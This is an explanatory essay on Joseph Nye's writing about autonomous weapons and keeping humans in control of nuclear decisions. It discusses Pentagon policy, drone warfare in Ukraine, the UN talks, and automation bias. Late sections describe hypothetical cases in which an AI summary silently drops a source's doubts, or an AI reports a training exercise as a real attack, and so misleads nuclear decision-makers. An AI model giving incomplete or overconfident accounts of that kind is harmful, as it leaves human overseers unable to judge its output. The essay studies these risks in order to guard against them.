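# Joseph Nye on Autonomous Weapons and Human Control of Nuclear Decisions

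## Who was Joseph Nye, and what did he say about AI and weapons?

Joseph Nye (1937–2025) was an American political scientist who taught at Harvard for half a century and left twice to serve in government, where he worked on nuclear proliferation, intelligence and defence. He is best known for coining the term "soft power". In his last years he also wrote briefly about two questions that armed forces face as artificial intelligence (AI) improves. One is whether to allow lethal autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without a further human decision. The other is how large a role to give machines in a government's decision to use nuclear weapons. Nye approached both questions from a background in nuclear policy, not computer science.

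### A career in nuclear policy and defence

Nye's first government job, from 1977 to early 1979, was deputy under secretary of state in charge of President Jimmy Carter's policy against the spread of nuclear weapons. He also chaired the National Security Council's committee on the subject, so he could summon officials from the Pentagon and the energy department as well as the State Department. Much of the work concerned plutonium, which can fuel reactors but can also go into bombs. In the early 1970s many people feared that uranium would run short and expected the world's reactors to run on plutonium. The Carter administration wanted plutonium to stay in the spent fuel, under international safeguards. In a 2024 interview, which Exclusive.kz reprinted as *Joseph S. Nye, Jr*, Nye, who was judging his own policy, called it a major reason why the world has nine nuclear-armed states when some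 had predicted dozens.

In that job, when he told foreign governments that they should not have nuclear weapons, they often asked why not, since the United States had them. He had no time to work out an answer in office, so he took the question back to Harvard, as he recalled in an oral history interview for the Rhodes Trust, *Joseph Nye*. His answer became the book *Nuclear Ethics* (1986). He spent much of the 1980s on a Harvard project about reducing the risk of nuclear war, and he went to Moscow about eight times. By the end of the decade, he and his colleagues were running meetings where American and Soviet veterans of the Cuban missile crisis, including Robert McNamara and Andrei Gromyko, reviewed what they had got right and wrong in 1962.

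Under President Bill Clinton, Nye chaired the National Intelligence Council in 1993 and 1994. The council produces intelligence estimates for the president. He then moved to the Pentagon, where he was assistant secretary of defense for international security affairs until late 1995 and handled relations with the defense ministries of nearly every country outside the former Soviet Union. He preferred the Pentagon job because he could push a policy there. He told the Rhodes Trust in an October 2024 interview that someone working in intelligence is like a Victorian child who may look but not touch. In the same interview, he named computers and nuclear weapons as the two inventions of his lifetime that had made a huge difference to the world. He died on 6 May 2025, aged 88. That day the Taipei Times ran a column of his on whether the rules against nuclear proliferation can survive the current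 shifts in world politics.

Most of what Nye wrote about AI and weapons came out of his work with the Aspen Strategy Group. He founded it in 1984 with Brent Scowcroft, President Gerald Ford's former national security adviser, and William Perry, later President Clinton's defense secretary, according to the group's *In Memory of Joseph S. Nye, Jr* (2025). Its members are former officials, academics, businesspeople and journalists who meet each summer in Colorado for a nonpartisan discussion of one national-security problem. Nye co-chaired the group for years with former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. The subject was technology in 2018 and AI in 2024, and Nye wrote a piece after each of those two meetings. The pieces mix his own opinions with reports of what other participants thought, so a given sentence may only summarize the discussion.

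### What he wrote, and how much of it there is

Six texts published between 2019 and 2024 touch on AI and weapons. Taken together, the relevant passages come to well under a thousand words.

- In 2019 Nye, Rice and the former diplomat Nicholas Burns signed the introduction to Bitounis and Price's *Technology and National Security*, the book of the 2018 Aspen meeting. One paragraph deals with keeping a "human in the loop", which the three call "a more nuanced debate". They observe that the US military already deploys highly autonomous systems, and they want the Pentagon and private firms to build ethical considerations into the planning of unmanned ones. They also report that some participants wanted large numbers of cheap, expendable systems with as much autonomy as possible. With three signatures on it, the text is weak evidence of what Nye in particular believed.

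- In November 2021 he reviewed *The Age of AI*, a book by Henry Kissinger, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. The review, *Our AI Odyssey* (2021), has five paragraphs on arms, about 340 words, and is the longest of his treatments. Nye warns that people may be unable to foresee what happens when learning systems fight each other, and that the temptation to strike first or escalate too soon will be strong even where a human is supposed to be involved. He also doubts that arms control will be easy. Inspectors can count missiles, but swarms of drones are harder to verify and the algorithms that guide them harder still. The last sentence of the passage is his most direct statement on nuclear weapons and AI: automaticity "should not be allowed anywhere near nuclear-weapons systems".

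- In April 2023, in an essay looking back at his 1986 book, *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* (2023), he gave AI two sentences. In one he lists it with the internet and cyberattacks as a source of new problems for command and control. In the other he mentions AI in autonomous weapons, "such as submarine drones", among the risks to anticipate and reduce.

- Later that year he answered questions for the Harvard Kennedy School about the essay and repeated the sentence on command and control almost word for word.

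- In May 2024 he described unofficial talks in Beijing between the Aspen group and China's Central Party School in a column, *US-China cooperation remains possible* (2024). One paragraph of it is on AI. The participants agreed that its military uses called for private discussion, and a retired Chinese general thought arms control unlikely but saw an opening for the two sides to work out what maintaining human control means. The general's remark is the most interesting thing in the paragraph, and it is not Nye's.

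- In July 2024 came the main text, *AI and National Security*, for Project Syndicate, a service that distributes opinion columns to newspapers. Two paragraphs, about 140 words, are on autonomous weapons, and they hold his fullest statement on when a machine may fire.

The rest of Nye's 2023 essay may explain why he chose submarine drones. He argues that stable deterrence depends partly on the oceans staying opaque enough to hide submarines armed with nuclear missiles, which can strike back even after a surprise attack. Drones that could find those submarines would undermine deterrence. This connection is an inference, since Nye does not draw it himself. But the Chinese side in Beijing raised a similar fear a year later, when, according to Nye, they defended their nuclear build-up partly on the ground that submarines may someday become vulnerable.

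Nye's name is also often linked to *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a study by Greg Allen and Taniel Chan for the Belfer Center, a research centre at the Harvard Kennedy School. Nye advised them on it in 2017. Allen and Chan drew lessons for AI policy from the history of nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biological technology, and proposed three goals: keeping America's technological lead, supporting peaceful use and reducing catastrophic risk. Nye was an adviser, not an author, so nothing in the study counts as a statement by him.

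AI was a side interest for Nye, even late in life. The Aspen Strategy Group's memorial notice lists nine of his contributions to its publications since 2009. One has AI in its title, and most of the others are about China. The list also includes a 2012 lecture, "Nuclear Lessons for Cybersecurity?", and Nye similarly applies nuclear experience to a newer technology throughout his 2024 column.

That column opens with Robert Oppenheimer and the physicists who feared their bomb might destroy humanity, and Nye uses them to raise the question of whether people can control the tools they make. He says AI can help national security by sorting through masses of intelligence, strengthening early-warning systems, improving logistics and checking computer code for weaknesses. The dangers he lists are autonomous weapons, programming errors, hostile AI that weakens cyber defences and biological attack,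 which he ranks among the most frightening. He cites a RAND estimate that reviving a virus similar to smallpox could cost as little as $100,000, while a vaccine could cost more than $1 billion. Nye reports that China had ample data and engineers but lacked the most advanced chips. The experts at Aspen put it a year or two behind the United States and had little hope of arms control for AI. Nye finds some encouragement in nuclear history, since governments agreed on a non-proliferation treaty in 1968 and the main suppliers agreed in 1978 to restrain their most sensitive exports, though he concedes that the technologies differ. He concludes, in the version that the Oman Observer printed as *Artificial intelligence and national security*, that technology moves faster than policy and that governments "need to pick up their pace".

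The group put the column first among the fifteen pieces in its collection *Intelligent Defense* (2024), ahead of contributions by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the political scientist Graham Allison and the retired general David Petraeus. According to a note in the collection, the contributors speak for themselves, so the column does not represent the group's position either.

### In, on and out of the loop

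Nye used the standard terms of this debate, in which "the loop" is the sequence from spotting a target to firing at it. Suppose a warship has a rapid-fire gun for shooting down missiles, and a missile appears over the horizon 20 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second. It will hit the ship in just over a minute. If the gun's range is only two kilometres, it can hit the missile only in the last seven seconds. Radar tracks the missile, a computer calculates where to aim, and the gun turns.

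With a human in the loop, the gun cannot fire until a sailor approves each attack. This may work for a single missile, because the sailor can study the screen and give approval before the missile comes into range. It would be harder with a dozen missiles coming from several directions.

With a human on the loop, the gun fires by itself once the target meets conditions that the crew has set. The sailor watches the same screen and can use a switch to stop the gun if, say, the supposed missile turns out to be a friendly helicopter. If the sailor hesitates, the gun still fires, whereas with a human in the loop it would not fire until the sailor acted.

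When the human is out of the loop, the gun fires by itself and nobody can intervene in time. This may be because nobody is watching, or because the engagement ends before a sailor at the screen, with a hand on the switch, can react. Whether a human is "on" or "out of" the loop therefore depends on the speed of the engagement as much as on the equipment. A crew can go from "on" to "out of" the loop without changing a setting if a faster missile arrives.

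The ship's gun is also the case militaries have the most experience with. In 2017 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, noted in *Why We Must Not Build Automated Weapons of War* that armed forces had so far used automated firing only in limited settings, to defend against high-speed rockets and missiles. Nye relies on the same case in his 2024 column, though he uses "on the loop" there in his own sense, to mean that people write a weapon's limits into its code beforehand.

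### Nuclear command and control

Nuclear command and control is the system of people, procedures, sensors and communications that warns leaders of an attack and carries their orders to use nuclear weapons or hold back. Satellites and radars detect what may be missile launches. Officers judge whether the signals are real and where the missiles are heading, then brief the leader and present possible responses. If the leader orders a strike, the order goes in code to the crews of submarines, bombers and missile silos, who check that it is genuine before acting. The system also has to prevent launches the leader has not ordered. Nye gave the example of Permissive Action Links, locks that improved control over the weapons.

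AI could be used at any of these steps, most of which come before the decision itself. In *'Skynet' Revisited*, the Arms Control Association warns of a system in which humans keep the final authority to launch while machines do most of the work of interpreting the enemy's intentions and narrowing down the responses. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024), published in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks, is more hopeful, arguing that AI used properly could lower nuclear risk by improving early warning. For the ship's gun, keeping a human in the loop means that one sailor approves one shot. A president's decision rests on a long series of other people's judgments, so a promise to keep a human in the loop has to specify which of those judgments it covers. The American pledge of 2022, quoted by CNAS (2023), includes steps well before the president's decision, since it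 covers "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President".

Nye treated the two kinds of weapon differently. In the 2024 column he accepted that a machine must sometimes fire without waiting for a person, and gave incoming missiles as his example. He never said the same of nuclear weapons, and his one direct sentence on them, from 2021, suggests the opposite view. Whether leaders might let a machine decide to start a nuclear war is a separate question. Christopher Ford, a former State Department official, observed in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026) that this is the first question most people think of about AI and nuclear weapons, and Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping addressed it in their statement of November 2024. Nye never explained in his texts on AI why nuclear weapons should be different, or how much of the nuclear apparatus he wanted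 to keep free of automation. "Anywhere near" sounds sweeping, yet three years later he counted stronger early-warning systems among the benefits of AI, without saying whether he meant nuclear warning. If he did, the most likely reading is that he objected to machines that act on a warning but not to machines that help people judge one.

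## Why did Nye accept weapons that fire without a human decision?

In two paragraphs of his 2024 column, as printed in the Oman Observer, Nye argues for letting some weapons fire by themselves because a person has no time to step in against an incoming missile. He acknowledges that the law of war requires armed forces to tell combatants from civilians, and that the Pentagon has long required a human in the loop before a weapon fires. But more than a decade of UN diplomacy has failed to produce a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and Nye writes that "the context matters", so people must tightly define in the weapon's code what it can and cannot do. He calls this having a human "on the loop" rather than "in the loop". He ends with Ukraine, where Russian jamming had forced Ukrainian troops to program their devices to make the final decision about when to fire.

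Nye concludes more from the missile example than it supports. Few other things move like a missile, and shooting one down seldom endangers civilians, so the duty to tell combatants from civilians hardly comes up. A drone that attacks vehicles and soldiers near a village raises that problem constantly. A soldier who surrenders is no longer a lawful target, though he may look much the same on camera as he did a minute earlier. Nye moves from missiles to Ukraine within a few sentences and never explains how software could make these distinctions. Perhaps he accepts autonomous fire only where there is no time to ask a person or no way to reach one. Even that limit could allow autonomous fire across much of a battlefield where jamming is heavy.

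### What the Pentagon requires

Nye's account of Pentagon policy is wrong, or at best loose. The Pentagon issued the policy, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not contain the words "in the loop". Its main rule is that designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the 2012 directive, notes in a CNAS commentary (2023) that the rewrite kept this wording, and that American diplomats had made it a central part of their position at the UN.

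A commander can exercise judgment well before a shot. An officer who sends a weapon to a particular area, for a particular hour, against a particular kind of target has exercised judgment, even if the weapon then attacks without anyone approving the individual target. The Pentagon does not forbid such weapons, but it requires a review. Three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and a panel of three must approve it again before troops receive it. Among other things, the officials check that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and that it will otherwise break off or seek the operator's input. They also consider the risk to people and things that are not targets, how the weapon will perform against an enemy trying to fool it, and whether it is legal. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of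 urgent military need. Congress has since passed a provision on notification of these waivers, which AGORA, an archive of AI laws, lists as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

A weapon that defends a base, a ship or a vehicle against a sudden or massed attack needs no senior review if an operator supervises it and it fires only at objects, not people. This is almost exactly Nye's missile case. The policy he thought prevented his exception therefore already included it, with two conditions he left out.

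His mistake is common. Even before the 2023 rewrite, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, criticized officials for using new terms that no policy defined. More than three years after the rewrite, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, still found no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. International forums have no agreed definition either, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Nye also never worked under the directive, which was issued 17 years after he left the Pentagon.

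The 2023 text may soon be replaced. On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version had appeared publicly by early December, so the 2023 text seems to be still in force.

### Two meanings of "on the loop"

In standard usage, the human on the loop, like the sailor with the switch, watches while the gun fires. The Pentagon calls a weapon "operator-supervised" if its operators can end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. Nye's human writes the limits beforehand and need not be watching when the weapon fires. If nobody else is watching either, most specialists would call that human out of the loop.

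The difference matters in situations that the people who wrote the limits did not expect. Suppose a drone may attack only tracked armoured vehicles, inside a box five kilometres wide, for 20 minutes. An armoured ambulance on tracks drives into the box. A supervisor with a live picture can see the red cross and call off the attack. With limits alone, the ambulance is safe only if somebody thought of armoured ambulances months earlier and the software can recognize the marking through smoke and mud.

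Limits set in advance still have advantages. Engineers can test them and lawyers can argue over them while nobody is in danger, whereas a supervisor may have two seconds to judge an alert and, after a hundred correct ones, may just trust the machine. But a military can use both preset limits and a supervisor, as the Pentagon does for the exempt defensive weapons, which must have limits on time and area as well as an operator who can step in. Nye's wording makes it sound as if the code could replace the operator.

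Some limits are also much easier to program than others. A drone can check its time limit with a clock and its permitted area with satellite positioning, as long as the signal holds. A limit such as "tracked armoured vehicles only" depends on image-recognition software, which learns from examples and makes mistakes that its programmers cannot list beforehand. Nye's 2021 warning about unpredictable learning systems applies here, though he did not return to it in 2024. If he was right, programmers can control where and for how long a weapon may attack much more reliably than what it will hit.

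It is also unclear which software should contain the limits. In *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 CSIS paper, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that people picture an autonomous weapon as a drone, while the more important choices are moving into the software that commands many drones. This software combines sensor data, assigns targets and works out when to strike. They want the Pentagon to count it as a weapon in its own right, which would bring it under the directive's reviews. Nye wrote of defining what "weapons" can and cannot do, but limits inside each drone would do little good if the software that picks the targets had none.

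### What jamming does to human control

A pilot usually steers a small attack drone by radio, using video that the drone sends back. Jamming blocks both the video and the pilot's commands, including any command to call off the attack. Nye presents Ukraine as a reason to have a human on the loop, which normally means a person who supervises the weapon and can stop it, but jamming removes that person's control too. If the drone carries on, only the limits that people set before takeoff restrain it.

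Under the 2023 directive, a weapon that cannot finish its attack within the intended limits must end it or get further input from an operator. If it has lost contact with the operator, it can only end the attack. The Department of Defense (2012) required more specifically that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned craft not attack targets an operator had not already selected if communications failed. The 2023 directive does not include this sentence. It lists jamming among the causes of failure that designers must guard against, but adds that minimizing failure does not mean never attacking.

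Nye's phrase about the final decision on "when to fire" could describe two kinds of drone that keep going after losing contact with their pilot. With the first, the pilot marked a particular tank before the signal dropped, and the drone only has to home in on it. The Pentagon classes this drone as semi-autonomous because a person chose the target, and its directive expressly allows such a weapon to handle the "timing of when to fire". The second kind flies into an area and attacks whatever its software identifies as a tank. It is fully autonomous, because the directive does not count choosing a model of tank as choosing a target. Read literally, Nye's phrase is closer to the first kind, which is not a lethal autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition.

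Recent evidence also suggests that homing is the more common of the two. According to CSIS, automatic target recognition and help with navigation are already routine in Ukraine, but most drones still depend on a continuous link to an operator. A typical strike with a single drone takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack. Despite the marketing, CSIS says, nobody has fielded a drone that can plan its route, find a target and strike it entirely on its own, though Russia has come closest with its V2U.

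They are inconsistent about this, calling the V2U "fully autonomous" and later writing in the same paper that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems and learning from every engagement. Their more cautious statement deserves more weight because it weakens their own case, while the later passage comes where they are urging the United States to move faster. Even partial automation matters in this war, because an error that occurs once in a thousand attacks would occur many times. Drones now carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, and Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of them a month.

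### Arguments for and against relying on preset limits

Nye's position is strongest in the case he started from, a ship under attack by a dozen missiles. The crew cannot approve each shot, and they could die if the gun had to wait for them. The targets are objects, the area is small and the crew is present, and these conditions do more than the lack of time to make the automation tolerable.

The CSIS authors would go much further. They argue that operators will not be able to keep up with the amount of data or the pace of decisions in a war between large drone forces. They also want to move people out of danger. When a US F-15E was shot down over Iran in April 2026, the operation to rescue its crew of two involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel, and a drone would not have needed one. They propose that American forces start experimenting with autonomy in controlled training and systematically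 study how the systems fail as autonomy expands. "Indefinite caution is not a neutral posture," they write, since Russia will learn from combat in the meantime. That is a reasonable argument for testing but a weaker one for letting drones attack people without supervision, because an army that lags behind Russia in autonomy may still have set the right limit.

Critics worry first that the weapons will hit the wrong thing. The Pentagon's list of possible causes of failure includes decoys, false signals, coding errors and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". An enemy who works out what a drone is programmed to attack can make something worthless look like a target, or avoid looking like one. Civilians do not know what the drone is programmed to attack, so they cannot take the same precautions. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, said in November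 2026 that AI is already used for targeting on the battlefield and that delaying a treaty puts civilians at risk.

It is harder to settle who is responsible for a mistake. Suppose the drone in the earlier example destroys a tracked farm vehicle and kills its driver. A programmer wrote the target description, officials approved the weapon and a commander picked the area, but none of them chose that vehicle. The Pentagon says that whoever authorizes, directs or operates such a weapon must use appropriate care and obey the law of war. This rule assigns responsibility fairly well when a commander sends a drone into an area full of farms, but badly when the commander had good reason to trust software that turned out to be wrong. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that neither version of the directive explains what "appropriate levels" of judgment are, and without a standard it is hard to show that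 anyone used too little judgment. The group also warns that once such weapons leave the country, the United States loses exclusive control over them. A foreign buyer might then loosen the limits that American officials approved.

The limits may loosen at home as well. A commander whose drones keep missing targets just outside the permitted area will ask for a larger one. The directive requires a new review when a weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially, but the waiver can be used to avoid that review. Democrats in Congress fear that the Trump administration wants to weaken safety protocols and human input, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

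The money gives them some reason to worry. The Pentagon set up a group for autonomous warfare in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million, and its request for fiscal 2027 was roughly $54 billion. In the autumn of 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Many people will soon have a professional interest in using these weapons more widely, though none of this proves that anyone will relax the limits.

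There is also a dispute over whether a supplier may set its own limits. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon wants its AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and in early 2026 it took coercive action against Anthropic after the company refused to remove safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

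### The UN talks after Nye's column

International rules could set some of these limits for every army. The main talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member countries and separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

In September 2026 the convention's expert group adopted a report on autonomous weapons. Magnus Løvold, who favours a treaty and followed the talks closely, calls the report heavily watered down and blames the United States and Russia. Even so, Travers (2026) noted in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, shortly before the convention's review conference opened on 16 November, that the text before the governments could form the basis of a future agreement.

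Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the first day. A clear majority nevertheless backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen countries wanted it within a year. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

Løvold (2026) describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the text was then weakened in stages. By Thursday evening somebody had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". On Friday delegates discussed a "framework protocol", though hardly anyone seemed to know what that was. At about two on Saturday morning the draft still called for negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly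 objected to that phrase and to "negotiate", and by half past three both had been removed. The conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain or whether it would be binding.

Løvold's headline blames both Russia and the United States, but in his account of the last night, Russia refused the final compromises, while the American role was mostly to weaken earlier drafts. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) also names Russia as the country that blocked formal negotiations. The talks will continue until 2028. *Killer robots* (Foulkes, 2026) reports that humanitarian groups complained that military AI is advancing far faster than diplomacy. Nye had made the same complaint two years earlier.

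Nye wrote only about the failure to agree on a ban. By 2026 the governments that wanted a treaty were asking for restrictions as well as prohibitions. A restriction could be much like the limits he had in mind, such as limits on the kinds of target a weapon may attack or how long it may search. He did not propose such a treaty. For now each government writes its own limits. Løvold thinks countries that want binding limits will have to negotiate them outside the convention, where Russia would have no veto.

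## What happens to nuclear decisions when AI shortens the time to think?

A president warned of incoming nuclear missiles has little time to decide, like the crew of a ship under attack, but Nye never suggested that a machine should make the president's choice. His 2023 essay on nuclear ethics helps explain why.

### The usability paradox

Nuclear weapons deter an enemy only if there is some chance that somebody will use them. But making them easier to use also makes it more likely that somebody will use them in a panic or by mistake. Nye called this the usability paradox and thought it had hardly changed since the 1980s. He compared nuclear weapons to a crystal ball because they let leaders foresee what a war would do. If the leaders of August 1914 could have seen 1918, with tens of millions dead and four empires gone, they might not have gone to war. Even with that foresight, somebody can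 still blunder. Making the weapons very hard to use is also risky, since a rival who feels sure that nobody will go nuclear may be more willing to start a conventional war.

Nye did not think governments could escape the paradox, so he asked what would make deterrence morally acceptable and took five maxims from the just war tradition. Self-defence is a just but limited cause. Governments should never treat nuclear weapons as normal weapons, and they should minimize harm to innocent people. They should reduce the risk of nuclear war in the near term and try to rely less on nuclear weapons over time.

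AI matters most for the near-term risk. Nye thought it was creating new problems for command and control, though he did not spell them out, and he expected accidents to become more likely as military and political systems grow more complex. He argued that "skepticism about overly complex systems" should lead governments to reject some policies. Nuclear hawks, he wrote, favor launch on warning, letting battlefield commanders decide on nuclear use, killing the enemy's leaders, and nuclear superiority. He thought these might strengthen deterrence but would also provoke the other side.

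The essay's ten principles for avoiding nuclear war are broad and do not mention launch on warning or delegated authority. They include enhancing stability in a crisis and limiting misperceptions through better communication. The fourth is "Reduce the impact of inevitable accidents". Nye also warned against excessive caution, which he called the owl's "frozen safety catch", so he presumably wanted a force that could still respond after an attack.

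Nye did not discuss how AI affects decision time in the essay, in the Harvard Kennedy School interview about it, or in the 2024 interview that Exclusive.kz reprinted. Applying his nuclear ethics to that question is therefore an inference. His 2021 review of *The Age of AI* comes closest, with its warning about the temptation to strike first or escalate too soon.

Nye's acceptance of deterrence depends on the risk falling. He cites the physicist Richard Garwin's calculation that if the chance of nuclear war is 1 percent this year and falls each year to 80 percent of the previous year's, the total for all time is only about 5 percent (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on). If the chance stayed at 1 percent a year, the total would be roughly 40 percent over 50 years. So a technology could do great harm just by keeping the annual risk from falling. These sums are only illustrations, and Nye himself warned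 against treating each year's risk as independent, because leaders learn from a scare. He thought war was less likely in 1963 because it had come so close in 1962.

### How many minutes a leader has

Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. Satellites detect it after two minutes, officers spend five judging whether the attack is real, and it takes another five to reach the president and explain the options. Sending the crews an order to fire and getting the missiles out of their silos takes five more. That leaves 30 − 2 − 5 − 5 − 5 = 13 minutes to decide. These figures are invented, and the table changes two of them.

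| Case (30-minute flight) | Detection | Assessment | Briefing | Order and launch | Left to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early detection | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 13 |
| Early detection, AI speeds up assessment | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 16 |
| Late detection | 15 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Late detection, AI speeds up assessment | 15 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Faster analysis saves three minutes here, fewer than the 13 lost to late detection. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), leaders traditionally had roughly 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and weigh a response, and hypersonic weapons cut this to single digits. Weapons such as Russia's Avangard use AI-enabled navigation and controls to manoeuvre around sensors, so the defender notices them later, even though they are not much faster than ordinary long-range missiles. The single-digit estimate may be too low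 for a country with good satellites, which can detect the heat of the rockets that launch these weapons. Such a country might lose the radar confirmation more than the first alert.

Whether faster analysis helps a leader depends on how the saved minutes are used. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making". In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the retired Air Force general Shanahan (2025) quotes this remark with approval because Cotton also promised that humans would keep the authority. But accelerating a decision doesn't necessarily give a leader more time to make it. A president could use three extra minutes to check a warning against a second sensor, but one who expects the enemy's AI-assisted staff to act sooner may respond sooner instead. People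 under severe time pressure also fall back on mental shortcuts, according to *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), the introduction to a collection of essays on the subject.

The deadline in the table exists only because the president wants to fire the missiles before their silos are hit. A country can choose not to depend on this policy, called launch on warning. The Stanford researcher Lin (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that a country without vulnerable missiles in silos would not need to launch on warning. Submarines at sea could retaliate hours later, if someone with authority survived and could reach them. Giving up silos might therefore give the president far more time to decide than any software could, though Lin takes no position on whether the United States should do so.

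AI could undermine this solution too. If it helped an enemy find a country's submarines, that country would have a new reason to fire early. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* lists launch on warning and handing nuclear authority to field commanders among possible government responses to such threats. Both are among the hawkish policies Nye criticized, and a government could adopt them without putting any AI in its own warning system.

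### The false alarm of 1983

In September 1983 Soviet sensors indicated that five incoming American missiles would explode in perhaps 20 minutes. It was a false alarm caused by sunlight reflecting off unusual clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, did not recommend a strike. He reasoned that a real American attack would almost certainly be much larger, since five missiles would do little damage to Soviet nuclear forces and would invite retaliation. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* uses the case to argue that an AI trained on the doctrine of the time might have chosen differently.

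Better image analysis might also have prevented the alarm by recognizing the sunlight, leaving Petrov with nothing to decide. Petrov's next step, asking whether the attack made sense, would have been harder for software. Lin makes a similar point about an AI that judges attacks from sensor data alone. If someone loaded a realistic training exercise into the live system by mistake, the AI would almost certainly report a real attack, because the data would look just like data from one.

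A second source of judgment matters even when the sensors are very good. If a system raises a false alarm once a century and a real attack comes once in a thousand years, about ten of every eleven alarms will be false. During a war, an alarm would be more likely to be real, and an officer would have to take that into account. Petrov's good judgment doesn't prove that people can be relied on to do this. The Brookings commentary concedes that another officer might well have read five missiles as an attempt to kill the Soviet leadership.

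### Deciding without being in control

Lin describes a chain of command in which AI does everything from processing the satellite data to giving the national leader a confident recommendation, and the leader then says yes or no. The leader is formally in the loop, but knows only what the system has reported and has no independent reason to doubt it, whereas Petrov at least knew something about how a nuclear war would probably start.

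Shanahan worries that the leader may not realize that AI was involved. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and many ordinary intelligence and weapons systems feed information into them or could do so. Suppose an analyst uses a language model to summarize reports of enemy troop movements, and the summary leaves out a source's doubts. A briefing that includes the summary makes war look imminent, so a missile warning two days later seems more believable than it should. This could happen without anyone giving AI a nuclear role. Shanahan wants American security leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment behind nuclear options. That would help, but a president with ten minutes to decide could do little with a disclosure except distrust the whole briefing.

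Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, agrees that putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security, but does not think more manual control is always better. When a US Navy F/A-18 takes off by catapult, its pilot keeps both hands off the control stick because the flight computer is more reliable. This example works for aircraft but applies poorly to nuclear warning, because the Navy can check the flight computer over many takeoffs, while there is no record of real nuclear attacks for checking an AI that detects them.

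Experiments can show, in part, how much people defer to such machines. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite good reasons to doubt it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, tested for it among cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets, of whom 236 completed the experiment. Each cadet tried to identify a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries, similar in age and education, who had done the same task in an earlier study. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than the public's. The researchers suspect that military education and training with AI helped, but they cannot prove it.

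This is encouraging only up to a point, because the survey took a median of 12 minutes and the reward was a bonus worth 0.1 percent of the course's points. A general who has been awake for two days and thinks a city is about to be destroyed may behave differently. Kahn and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people made more of these errors when the automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. By that logic, people would find it hardest to doubt a false warning from a system that had worked perfectly for 20 years.

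People can also trust machines too little. "Black Box Warfare", whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports an experiment in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real AI targeting system. They showed distrust of the algorithm rather than automation bias, especially when a strike threatened heavy collateral damage. If the same held for nuclear warning, officers would be quick to question an alarm, which would help if the alarm were false. Explanations of the AI's recommendations reduced the distrust. That may be useful in ordinary targeting, but a plausible explanation could also have made the false warning of five missiles more convincing.

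### How much danger does AI add?

Shanahan expects the dangers to outweigh the benefits if AI greatly speeds up nuclear decisions or reduces human involvement in them. He worries most that small errors will spread through connected systems and give leaders false confidence in what they are seeing. But he sees clear value in using AI for warhead design and weapon safety. In September 2025, he wrote that he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear communications systems or formal decision procedures.

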